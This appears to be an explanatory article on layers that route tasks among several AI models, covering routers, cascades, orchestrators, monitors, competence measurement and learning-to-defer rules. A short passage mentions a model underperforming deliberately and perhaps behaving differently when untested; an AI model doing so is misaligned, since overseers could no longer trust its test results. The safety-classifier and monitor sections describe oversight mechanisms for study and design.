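# Coordinating layers over several AI models, and how they detect a model working outside its competence

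## What a coordinating layer does and the forms it takes

A coordinating layer is the part of an AI system that decides which of several models handles a task, monitors the work, and reassigns the task if the model cannot do it well. Each model, together with its instructions (the prompt), tools and budget, is called a module. Most modules use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Many work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps and using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. The layer itself can be a person, a set of fixed rules or an AI agent, the same options that Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026) describe for directing a business process in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*.

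Companies combine modules partly to save money. A large general-purpose model can handle most requests, but Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues note in *Doing More with Less* that it can use a disproportionate amount of money and energy on simple ones. A small model answers those more cheaply and usually faster. Companies also combine modules to get specialist skill. In *Building multi-agent systems*, the AI company Anthropic describes a legal module that needs so much case law and regulation in its working text that the material would overwhelm a generalist. Separate modules can also have separate permissions. In a worked example from Anthropic, several modules prepare a sales proposal, and the one that calculates the price receives only the pricing rules and the number of seats, so it has little else to leak or damage if it goes wrong.

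More modules do not always help. Anthropic found that several agents sharing a task typically used three to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) as a single agent on equivalent work. A system that only picks one model per request adds far fewer. Anthropic also saw teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then find that better instructions for one agent worked just as well.

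To compare these systems, suppose a company gives its staff an assistant with three modules, backed by a human lawyer. Module A is a cheap, fast general model, Module B is a stronger, more expensive general model, and the third module is a model specialised in contract law. The lawyer is slow and costs much more than any of the models, but can take responsibility for legal advice. An employee types, "Can we drop the cleaners before the end of the year, and what would it cost us?" The contract on file lets the company leave with 60 days' notice at no charge, but a separate amendment, signed later by both sides, adds an exit fee, so answering correctly requires finding the amendment.

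### The layer's four jobs

A coordinating layer assigns tasks, watches the work, intervenes when something goes wrong, and keeps a record of who did what. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, covers all four jobs in a framework for handing work between AI agents and people. The framework is an untested design proposal, but it is a good guide to what each job involves.

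When the layer assigns a task, it chooses a module and sets that module's tools, spending limit and degree of freedom. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish narrow tasks with strict specifications from open-ended ones, in which the module may set its own sub-goals and delegate parts of the work. A module that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part requires. Otherwise, a fault in the last module of a long chain could affect everything the first module had access to.

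A coordinating layer can monitor only a model's result or also the process that produced it. If the company's layer checks only the final reply to the employee, it can evaluate only a sentence about notice periods. If it also tracks which files the module opened, it can detect that the module never opened the amendment. Process monitoring uses more resources, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend it for tasks that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the outcome.

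The layer can intervene when a module misses its performance targets, overspends, stops responding, or produces something that fails a check. It can then adjust the module's settings, give the task to another module, or divide the work differently. A deferral is a decision to pass the task on instead of relying on the module's own answer. It is also an escalation if the task goes to something more capable or with more authority, such as module B or the lawyer. The system can also abstain, which means that it returns no answer and tells the user so. Tomašev and colleagues would base the choice on reversibility. The layer can automatically reassign a failed task whose effects are easy to undo, such as a draft reply about the cleaners. A failure in a critical task with permanent effects, such as a termination letter that has already gone out, should stop the work or bring in a person.

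The record matters most after a failure. If the company cancels and then receives a bill for the exit fee, somebody will want to find out whether module A overlooked the amendment or the layer never gave A access to the folder that held it, because the two faults need different repairs. *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes Anthropic's hosted service for agents, which keeps a log of every model call, tool call and result. The software can add to this log but not rewrite it, so an engineer can reconstruct a whole run.

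### Five forms

The forms below differ mainly in how much information is available at the moment of decision.

A router picks one module from the request, before any module has worked on it. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey by Moslem and Kelleher (2026), describes this as a single decision that maps a query to one model in the pool. The router has the wording of the request and, in better-informed designs, facts about the modules such as price, response time and specialism. A common use, described in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, is to send easy or common questions to a small model and hard or unusual ones to a stronger model. The employee's question contains no legal vocabulary, so a router could well class it as everyday office business and choose module A, which reads the main contract and replies that leaving is free. If the employee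 had written "termination clause", the same router would probably have chosen the contract-law model.

A cascade tries a cheap module first and passes the task on if the answer looks unreliable. It can therefore examine an answer as well as the request. It may also have the probabilities that the model gave to its own words, or the result from a verifier, meaning any test, program, model or person that checks the output. However, the company pays, and the employee waits, for a first attempt that may be discarded. FrugalGPT, one of the cascades that Moslem and Kelleher review, works through a fixed list of models. After each attempt, a small language model scores the question and answer together for reliability. The system returns the answer if the score reaches the threshold for that step, and otherwise calls the next model. In the company's case, module A again replies that leaving is free.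 A low score sends the question on to the contract-law model, which may find the amendment. But a fluent answer that looks complete can score well, and then the mistake reaches the employee.

An orchestrator is a model that splits a task into parts and hands them out to other modules, its workers. This form suits tasks whose parts nobody can list in advance. The orchestrator starts with the whole request, then depends largely on what the workers send back. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that defines each worker by an instruction, a selection of background material, a set of tools and an underlying model. Each worker returns a short summary, any relevant files, and error messages if it failed. In the Anthropic product documented in *Multiagent orchestration*, each worker keeps its own conversation history, and the orchestrator can ask it follow-up questions.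 For the cleaners, module B might have module A search the files, pass the findings to the contract-law model, and write the reply itself. If A's search finds only the main contract, the contract-law model gives a sound analysis of an incomplete file. B could ask A about amendments, but it has no reason to from either report.

The weaker model can also be in charge. A small executor does the whole task and consults a stronger advisor when it reaches a decision it cannot settle. Anthropic described this pattern in *The advisor strategy* (2026) and reports that it scored higher on several benchmarks than the executor alone. The executor decides when to ask, based on its work so far, and the advisor is not involved unless it does. Anthropic suggests asking before committing to an approach, when an error keeps coming back, and before declaring the task complete. According to Anthropic's *Advisor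 tool* documentation, the advisor receives the executor's full transcript, including tool results, but has no tools and returns only advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens of text. So if module A consults module B about the cleaners, B cannot open the amendment that A missed, but it can advise A to look for one, which may be all that A needs.

In the last form, a monitor checks a module for one specified condition and, if the condition is met, hands over to a fallback, which is a module or procedure that the designers chose in advance. The monitor applies its test to the current request, the output, or both, and does not need to compare modules or judge the answer as a whole. Control engineers use this arrangement in safety-critical systems such as aircraft, where a trusted controller takes over once a monitor detects that an untrusted one has broken a safety rule. The company's monitor could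 check for any draft that would end a contract. It would let Module A answer the employee's question, whether or not the answer was right, but if Module A drafted a notice ending the cleaners' contract, the monitor would send the draft to the lawyer.

The fallback need not be the stronger module. Anthropic runs small classifiers alongside its model Claude Fable 5 to detect requests for certain biology tasks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that flagged requests go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to someone with bad intentions. These classifiers guard against misuse rather than test Fable 5's competence, but the same mechanism can serve either purpose. Anthropic's apps notify the user of the switch and label the response with the model that answered. Developers who build on the models directly receive a marked refusal instead and can set up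 the retry on another model themselves, as *Refusals and fallback* describes.

Working systems often mix these forms. Moslem and Kelleher describe several that route first and then run a cascade on the chosen model's output. A company could add a monitor to any of them.

### What mixture-of-experts means

The term "mixture-of-experts" refers to the inside of a single neural network, though it sounds as if it could describe a coordinating layer over several models. The network contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small routing component that activates a few of them for each piece of input. In a language model, this happens for each token, usually in many layers of the network. Developers normally train the experts and the routing component together. An expert passes numbers to the next layer and never produces an answer, so nobody can give it a contract question, grade the result,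 or send the question to a lawyer instead.

A coordinating layer works with models that can each do a task alone. Moslem and Kelleher limit their survey to models that developers trained independently, with the routing mechanism as a separate layer. R2R, a system they also describe, has a coordinating layer in this sense even though it switches between a small and a large model for individual tokens, because both are complete models. Module B may well be a mixture-of-experts network, but the layer above it still treats it as one module.

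### Calibration and discrimination

Many coordinating layers rely on a score, either a confidence that the module states or a rating from a verifier. A score can be good in two ways that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If confidence is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates successes from failures. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

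Suppose module A answers 100 contract questions, gets 70 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 70%. Its calibration on this set is perfect, but it has no discrimination. Right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold the company sets will pass on either all 100 questions or none.

Suppose A instead gives 99% confidence to each of the 70 right answers and 95% to each of the 30 wrong ones. Its average confidence is 97.8% against a success rate of 70%, which is very poor calibration, but its AUROC is 1. A layer that treats these confidences as true probabilities and accepts every answer above 90% will accept all 30 wrong answers, while one with a threshold of 97% will reject them all.

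The second fault is much easier to repair. Once the company has graded a sample of A's answers, it can learn that a score of 95% from this module means "wrong" and convert the scores accordingly, at least for questions like those in the sample. Identical scores of 70% can't be corrected this way, because they carry no information about which 30 answers are wrong. The layer needs discrimination to pick out which questions to route away from module A, and calibration when it needs a real probability, for instance to compare A's chance of success with a required level.

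## What it means for a module to be outside its competence

A module's competence is its probability of meeting a stated standard on a stated kind of task, with stated tools and a stated budget. A task is outside the module's competence if that probability is below the level the task requires. For example, if the company wants 90% of contract questions answered correctly and module A answers 70% correctly, contract questions are outside A's competence, even though it gets most of them right.

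The definition refers to a kind of task because a single result can easily mislead. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail one question because of a random slip in generating text, ambiguous wording, or software that misreads its answer. The paper therefore judges models on groups of similar test items. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise counts a model as capable of a task only if its chance of success, within a limit on computation, is above a threshold, which excludes lucky guesses.

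### What moves the boundary

Changing any part of the definition can move a task inside or outside a model's competence. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model on six sets of questions, with an AI judge grading the answers. The largest Gemma earned full marks on 98.8% of the HumanEval programming problems, but on only 58.3% of the questions in MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. If the required level is 80%, the programming problems are inside its competence and the academic questions are outside.

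Whether a task is outside a model's competence depends as much on the marking standard as on the kind of task. The judge gave full marks only to answers it rated correct and complete. When Garg and Sagtani checked only whether the model had chosen the right option on the MMLU questions, the same model scored 82.1%, which puts the questions back within its competence.

A budget can limit money, time or the length of an answer. The largest Gemma typically took 10.6 seconds to respond, and the next largest took 2.8. If the company allows five seconds per reply, the largest model will usually exceed the limit, so it is less competent for this purpose even though it is more accurate.

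Tools can help one model more than another. Anthropic had two of its models play the card game Slay the Spire with and without files for keeping notes. The files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. A test without tools can therefore be a poor guide to how two modules will compare with tools.

The required accuracy depends on how serious a mistake would be. A module that is right 82% of the time may be good enough to draft replies that the lawyer will check, but not to advise employees directly.

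### Four ways to represent competence

The simplest record of what a module can do is a list of skills that its developer declares. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different suppliers work together, puts this list on an "agent card", which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines as a "self-describing manifest". In a sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation, a skill has a name, a description, tags, an example request, and input and output formats, but no success rate. The card for the contract-law model could list "reviews commercial contracts" whether the model gets 60% of them right or 95%. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, warns that matching a request to a skill description does not prove that the agent has the skill or permission to use it.

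*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a more informative declaration. In its example, an agent's declaration gives a reliability of about 0.91 for summarising indemnification clauses, the test behind that figure, and a warning that accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens. The claim covers one version of the software and expires after 30 days. The repeatable test matters most, because a developer can easily inflate a number given without one.

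A skill matrix adds a record of past work. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes an orchestrator that compares each task's requirements with each worker's tools, input and output formats, and past performance. Zhou left testing the system to future work. Both the list and the matrix also depend on somebody correctly stating what the task requires. If the layer labels the question about the cleaners "office administration", it will match the question to a module with that skill, which won't help.

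A table of pass rates by category shows a module's measured competence rather than its declared competence. The table below shows the percentage of answers that received full marks from the judge in Garg and Sagtani's study, which also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

| Question set | Gemma 4 26B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 98.2 | 67.7 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 98.8 | 71.1 |
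| Medicine (MedQA) | 84.4 | 66.7 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 54.5 | 65.5 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 69.4 | 75.6 |
| Conversation (ShareGPT) | 49.4 | 48.0 |
| All questions | 63.3 | 63.2 |

A layer with a required level of 80% could give Gemma the programming and medical questions but could give Llama no questions at all, even though the two models look interchangeable from their totals.

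Category scores can hide differences between models, just as total scores can. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared two variants of a Mistral model on 250 multiple-choice questions about humorous misspellings of names. The first got 109 right and the second 113, but the first was about 30 percentage points better on questions whose correct answer was A, and the second was about 35 points better where it was C. A table also has no entry for a request that fits none of its categories.

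The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, gives each question its own difficulty instead of sorting questions into categories. Each module has an ability θ and each question a difficulty d. *RIDE* (2025), which applies the model to mathematical questions for language models, gives the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = σ(θ − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When a model's ability θ equals a question's difficulty d, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and it rises as ability exceeds difficulty. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties together from a grid of which models answered which questions correctly. Only the difference between θ and d affects the probability, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

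Suppose module A has an ability of 1, module B an ability of 3, and the question about the cleaners a difficulty of 2. A's chance of answering correctly is σ(−1), or 27%, and B's is σ(1), or 73%, so escalating from A to B would gain 46 percentage points. To reach a required level of 90%, a module's ability must exceed the difficulty by about 2.2. B is therefore competent only on questions with a difficulty of up to 0.8, and this one is outside the competence of both modules. If the company accepts 70%, the required margin falls to about 0.85 and B's limit rises to 2.15, so the question is within B's competence.

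*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) sets out two common extensions. One adds a number for how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. The other adds both that number and a minimum chance of success, to allow for guessing. If the question about the cleaners had four options, a random guess would have a 25% chance of being right, and A's probability of success would rise from 27% to 45% without A knowing any more about contracts.

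The Rasch model's main weakness is that it gives each module a single ability, so if it predicts that B will do better than A on one question, it predicts the same for every question. Neither extension changes this. The Rasch model therefore can't represent a specialist such as the contract-law model, which might beat B on contracts and lose to it on everything else. Luo and colleagues found the same problem with two general models with 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug. Their scores on 5,761 questions differed by only seven correct answers, but OpenBuddy was better at ordering adjectives and Smaug at a type of logic puzzle. To capture such differences, Luo and colleagues place models and questions on a map and lower a model's predicted chance of success on questions far from it. A company could also estimate a separate ability for each category. Both methods still require an estimate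 of each new question's difficulty.

An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which an automated system is qualified to operate. For an automated vehicle, it might specify motorways, daylight and dry weather. The company could write one for module A that covers contracts in English, under 20 pages, with no amendments. A layer can often check such conditions before any work starts, without estimating difficulty.

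However, a module can fail inside its domain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network that locates a runway in a camera image. An image can meet every condition in the domain while the network misses the features that matter, such as the runway's edges. An error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. A domain can also exclude tasks that the module would do well, such as contracts in Spanish. And the layer can apply a condition only if it has the relevant facts. The cleaners' contract is outside module A's domain because it has an amendment, but the layer can't tell until something finds the amendment.

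### Novelty

An input is novel, or out-of-distribution, if it differs from the examples that developers used to train or test the module. Many monitors look for such inputs, assuming that a model does well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should instead look for the inputs that the model gets wrong, which it calls out-of-model-scope. A novelty detector will miss the error when a network misclassifies a picture that closely resembles its training data, and will reject a correct answer when the picture is unusual.

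To find out how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of novel images and ran two neural networks on every pairing, giving 54 cases. In 18 of these, the novel images showed things outside the network's categories, so the network was bound to get them wrong. These cases should suit a novelty detector best, but in at least half of them the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. The detector missed a larger share when the novel images were ordinary ones with changes in brightness, blur or resolution, or with small changes meant to fool the network. It also rejected many correct answers.

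These results come from image classifiers, which normally give the same answer each time they receive the same picture. A language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so a probability describes its competence better than a fixed list of inputs. It is also harder to tell whether an input is new to a language model, because the training text is vast and developers seldom publish it.

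### Permission and refusal

A module's competence is how well it does tasks that it is allowed to do and really tries to do. A module can be very good at a task its developer forbids, as with the biology requests that Claude Fable 5's classifiers pass to Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these include many requests in virology, toxicology and drug design that could be used for both research and weapons. Opus 5 also receives a narrow set of requests about developing advanced language models. Requests about offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware, go to Opus 4.8. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If a user tries to extract Fable's private reasoning, Anthropic blocks the request and no other model answers.

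When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, these safeguards covered almost all biology questions, and Anthropic reported that they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. On August 6, Anthropic updated the biology classifier, rewriting its rules and retraining it to let more harmless questions through. In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable can now answer most everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results. The update expanded what Fable was allowed to answer without changing its ability in biology.

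A switch to a fallback model can be a sign that the original model is highly competent. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 hands sensitive biology requests to Opus 5 because Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology. Opus 5 has no such fallback because Anthropic considers it less able to carry out the long research projects that could create serious risks.

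A layer that records every fallback as a failure will therefore underrate the stronger model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers of Fable 5 could either count a refusal as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer instead. Neither method measures Fable's own ability on the refused tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Anthropic acknowledges that a newer cybersecurity classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which can also lower programming scores. Developers can separate refusals from server overloads in their records, because Anthropic's marked refusals usually name a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", while an overloaded server produces an error.

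Refusals that the model writes itself are harder to interpret, as are answers that are deliberately worse than the model could give. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which better prompting or adjustments inside the model can bring out, from absent ones, which require further training. If module A fails with one prompt and succeeds with another, the ability was latent, but A did not necessarily hold back on purpose, since the first prompt may have been badly written. The layer should pass the task on in either case. If A underperformed deliberately, though, the company also has reason to distrust its test results, since A may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

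### Missing information

Module A never received the amendment, so its answer to the employee was that leaving would be free. To find out whether A can interpret amendments, the company has to give it one. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses this idea to test models that process images as well as text. It measures success on one step of a task under three conditions: the model works as usual, the tester supplies correct results for the earlier steps that this step depends on, or the tester supplies false results for them.

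Suppose A answers 40% of questions about exit fees correctly when it has to find the documents itself, and 92% when someone attaches them. If the required level is 90%, A is competent to interpret the documents but not to find and interpret them. The company should improve the search or give it to another module, and can leave the interpretation with A. If the company instead attaches an outdated amendment and A's success rate falls to 10%, A is relying on the document it receives without checking whether it is current, so a faulty search would do more harm than no search.

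### Faulty measurement

A model can appear to be outside its competence because the test is flawed. Garg and Sagtani had four Gemma 4 models each answer 51,689 questions, which gave 206,756 pairs of question and model. For 17% of the questions, the judge did not give full marks to any of the four. Garg and Sagtani found three ways in which other problems had been counted as inability, so the 17% may overstate the limit on what choosing among these models can achieve.

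One problem was truncation. They capped answers at 256 tokens on MMLU and 512 on MedQA, a set of medical questions, which cut off 65% and 57% of the answers respectively. A model that was still explaining its reasoning at the cutoff might never have stated its choice. Another problem was answer format. On MMLU, the marking software could not find an option letter in 12.4% of the smallest model's answers and 5.4% of the largest model's, which made the smaller model look worse than it was. Many of these answers were also truncated.

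The other source of error was the judge, a Gemma 4 model with the same weights as one of the four models it graded. On MMLU it gave full marks to only 58.3% of the largest model's answers, although 82.1% of those with a readable letter had the right one. On MedQA it was too lenient, giving full marks to 88.8% when only 83.3% had the right letter, because confident, well-organised medical prose could earn full marks with the wrong option.

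Garg and Sagtani conclude that the judge overstated the share of unsolvable questions on MMLU (20.5%, against about 17.9% when scored by option letter) and understated it on MedQA (3.0%, against about 16.7%). But the option-letter figures are the error rates of the largest model alone. A smaller model may have answered some of those questions correctly, so the share that all four models got wrong is probably lower. A fairer comparison uses the largest model's failure rate under both scoring methods. On MMLU it drops from 41.7% under the judge to 17.9% by option letter, and on MedQA it rises from 11.2% to 16.7%. A layer that used the judge's scores would move academic questions away from a model that could handle them and rely too heavily on that model for medical ones. The judge's scores also distorted the examples Garg and Sagtani used to train their routers.

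They recommend setting length limits that cut off fewer than 5% of answers, and checking an AI judge against known correct answers wherever these exist. Scoring against known answers still leaves some room for error. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model's score depended on doing better on questions with a particular correct answer, such as "Yes" or "A". When they removed this part of the score, two models whose totals differed by 14 questions out of 5,761 moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in a ranking of 1,348 models. The pattern may partly reflect real differences between the questions, but it was stronger when they scored option letters than when they scored the text of the options.

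### Three hard cases

Suppose module A tells the employee that ending the cleaners' contract will incur a fee. It has not opened the amendment and is guessing based on how many service contracts have such a fee. The answer is right, but that doesn't make A any more competent. The company could expose the guess by asking about other contracts, some with a fee and some without, because lucky guesses are less likely to continue over several questions. Someone who guesses at random has a 25% chance of getting one four-option question right, but only about a 0.1% chance of getting five right in a row.

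Suppose module B has answered hundreds of questions about notice periods, 95% of them correctly, and gets the next one wrong. If the required level is 90%, such questions are still inside B's competence, because a module with 95% accuracy will get about one in 20 wrong. Models can make errors even on their training data. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. The wrong answer can still harm the employee, so the layer may need a verifier to catch it. But one error doesn't justify sending all questions about notice periods to another module.

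Finally, suppose A receives a contract in a layout it has never handled and answers correctly. Whether the task is within A's competence depends on whether A's success rate on contracts with that layout meets the company's required level, so neither the unfamiliar layout nor one correct answer is enough to decide. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at the first step and to 55.2% at the next. With a required level of 80%, the slightly brightened images were within the network's competence and the brighter ones were outside it. With a required level of 90%, both were outside.

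## When a task should pass to another module

Sometimes a task should stay with a module even though it is outside that module's competence, because passing it on takes time and money and the next module may do no better. The decision depends on how much time and money each option takes and how likely it is to succeed. Researchers worked out the rule in stages, starting with a machine that could not pass its work on.

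### Chow's reject rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. A machine that reads handwritten digits, for instance, could set an unclear one aside. Suppose a wrong answer costs L and a rejection costs a smaller, fixed amount r. If the system's best answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the best policy under Chow's model is to reject whenever this expected cost exceeds r. The system should therefore answer only if

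p ≥ 1 − r/L

The penalties for errors and rejections determine how competent the system must be to answer. If the penalty is 100 for an error and 40 for a rejection, the system should answer when it has at least a 60% chance of being right. If the penalty for an error rises to 1,000, it should answer only when that chance is at least 96%.

The rule assumes that p is the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimates of p are inaccurate, a single threshold does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. A company could similarly set a stricter threshold for contract questions if module A tends to be overconfident about them.

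### Deferring to one expert

Chow's rule assigns every rejection the same penalty, whatever happens next. But somebody usually has to decide the rejected case, and that person is better at some cases than at others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the loss that the next decision-maker would incur on that case. They called this learning to defer, and proved that it is equivalent to learning with a reject option if the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case.

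One example is a model that screens for melanoma and can pass cases to a doctor. The model is inaccurate on melanomas without pigment, so a reject rule, which passes on cases where the model is uncertain, would send these to the doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should defer more readily than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

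Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state that when all errors are equally serious and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the model should defer if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the input. The expert may have information that the model lacks, such as a company lawyer's memory of negotiating the amendment to the cleaners' contract. The coordinating layer doesn't need that information, because it can learn from the lawyer's past answers which kinds of question the lawyer gets right.

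The option to defer can also change what a model should learn. Mozannar and Sontag describe a task with two groups of cases. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. A model trained alone on both groups will probably fit neither. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

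### Choosing among several options

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended the rule to any number of experts. The task goes to the expert most likely to be right, unless the model's own chance is higher. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, also allow each expert to charge a fee. If option j has a price k_j and is right with probability p_j, its total expected cost is

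C_j = k_j + L(1 − p_j)

The layer should choose the option with the lowest total. Suppose the company has these figures for questions like the one about the cleaners.

| Option | Chance of being right | Price | Total if an error costs 100 | Total if an error costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | 0.70 | 1 | 31 | 1,501 |
| Module B | 0.85 | 10 | 25 | 760 |
| Lawyer | 0.95 | 200 | 205 | 450 |

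When an error costs 100, the question should go to module B, which costs 9 more than A but saves 15 on average because it is 15 percentage points more accurate. When an error costs 5,000, the question should go to the lawyer. With these prices and probabilities, A is the best choice if an error costs less than 60, B if it costs between 60 and 1,900, and the lawyer if it costs more than 1,900.

Now suppose a question is so obscure that A has a 0.10 chance of being right and B a 0.12 chance, and that an error again costs 100. A's total is 1 + 90 = 91, B's is 10 + 88 = 98, and the lawyer's is still 205. The rule leaves the question with A, which will get nine out of ten such questions wrong. The arithmetic is correct, since B's two extra percentage points of accuracy save only 2 and cost 9, but every option is bad.

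If the company adds abstention at a cost of 40, abstention has the lowest total cost. It also gives the layer an absolute standard, as rejection did in Chow's rule. At these prices, A must be right more than 61% of the time, and B more than 70%, to be better than abstaining.

The cost of abstention can be hard to estimate. If it stayed at 40 when an error cost 5,000, abstaining would be cheaper than any option in the table, and the company would never consult its lawyer on a serious question. That would make sense only if leaving such a question unanswered cost just 40, but an employee who gets no answer before the notice deadline could cost the company far more.

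Some companies can't put a price on an error but do have a budget. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) proves that the router with the highest average quality within a spending limit picks the model with the highest estimated quality minus λ times estimated cost, choosing randomly between some ties. λ depends on the budget, and developers can find it from past data. If quality means the probability of being right, this is the same rule with λ = 1/L, so every budget implies a price for errors.

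### Training a router to follow the rule

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so developers train a router on past examples. They want to minimise the number of errors plus the fees, but standard training can't do this directly. It improves a model through many small adjustments, and most of these flip no decisions and leave the number of errors unchanged, so the count doesn't show which adjustments help. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

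*Who Should Predict?* (2023) explains that a surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it is equivalent to minimising the original loss when the router can take any form. If the surrogate is inconsistent, a router trained perfectly on unlimited data could still send tasks to the wrong module. Mozannar and Sontag introduced the first consistent loss for deferring to one expert when there are more than two possible answers, and Verma and colleagues introduced the first consistent losses for several experts.

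Consistency concerns the final decisions, so a consistent loss may still produce poor probabilities. In one of the two losses that Verma and colleagues studied, the router gives each expert a score, and the estimated chance that an expert is right is its score divided by one minus the sum of all the experts' scores. Two experts with scores of 0.3 and 0.4 would have estimated chances of 100% and 133%, which may rank them correctly but are poorly calibrated. With the other loss, the router estimates each expert's chance separately, and the estimate is always between 0% and 100%.

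Ordinary consistency may not be enough, because real routers are limited to the forms their developers allow. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out that training with the earlier losses for several experts could miss a perfect router even when the allowed forms included one. They constructed losses that are guaranteed to find it, including one that is also consistent in the ordinary sense. They also cover the case where the modules already exist and only the router needs training, as in the company's case. That result requires additional assumptions when there are more than two modules.

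These guarantees describe where training should end, but training can still fail before it gets there. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, trained an image classifier together with a router over 8, 16 or 32 simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped. With the 2025 loss that had both guarantees, the classifier got about 10% of images right, no better than guessing among the ten categories. An older consistent loss rewards every expert that is right, so each redundant expert makes the training updates larger. With this loss, the whole system's accuracy fell from 81.5% with 8 experts to 71.2% with 32.

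A third loss avoids this by rewarding only the highest-scoring expert among those that are right, but it lowers the scores of the others. In a test with a rare specialist, a system trained with this loss never chose the specialist on examples that other experts also got right. Montreuil and colleagues propose a loss that trains the system to estimate each expert's chance of success separately from the classifier's. With this loss, the system chose the specialist 99.4% of the time in that test, and it reached 91.9% accuracy with the 32 overlapping experts.

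The differences were much smaller in tests with real human labellers and an image network that stayed fixed. With 20 human responses per image, the new loss reached 96.2% and the others between 94.6% and 96.0%. A company that routes among finished models is closer to this case, so it may gain little from changing its loss.

*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) provides consistent losses for training several classifiers and their router together, including in a cascade. A cascade is harder because each decision to stop must account for all the possible outcomes and costs of continuing. Its guarantee is also weaker. For a router with T models and K possible answers, the avoidable cost is at most T(K − 1) times the remaining avoidable surrogate loss. For a cascade, the factor is 2^(T−1) × (K − 1). With four possible answers, the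 factors for a router and a cascade are 9 and 12 with three models, but 30 and 1,536 with ten. The guarantee is weakest when stopping and continuing are about equally good at every decision, so a cascade that makes clear decisions has a better guarantee.

### Why low confidence is not enough

Many cascades pass a task on whenever the first model's confidence is below a threshold. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for a cascade of two models. The task should continue only if

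p₂ − p₁ > c

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' chances of being right and c is the cost of the second model as a fraction of the cost of an error. The first model's price does not appear, because the company has already paid it. If the second model is always right, p₂ is 1 and the rule becomes Chow's.

Suppose running the contract-law model costs 10 and an error costs 100, so c is 0.10. On the question about the cleaners, module A has a 50% chance of being right and the contract-law model has a 90% chance, so A should pass the question on. On a question about a broken printer, A has a 40% chance and the contract-law model 20%, so A should keep it. A threshold of 45% on A's confidence would wrongly keep the first question and pass on the second, even if A's confidence were perfectly calibrated.

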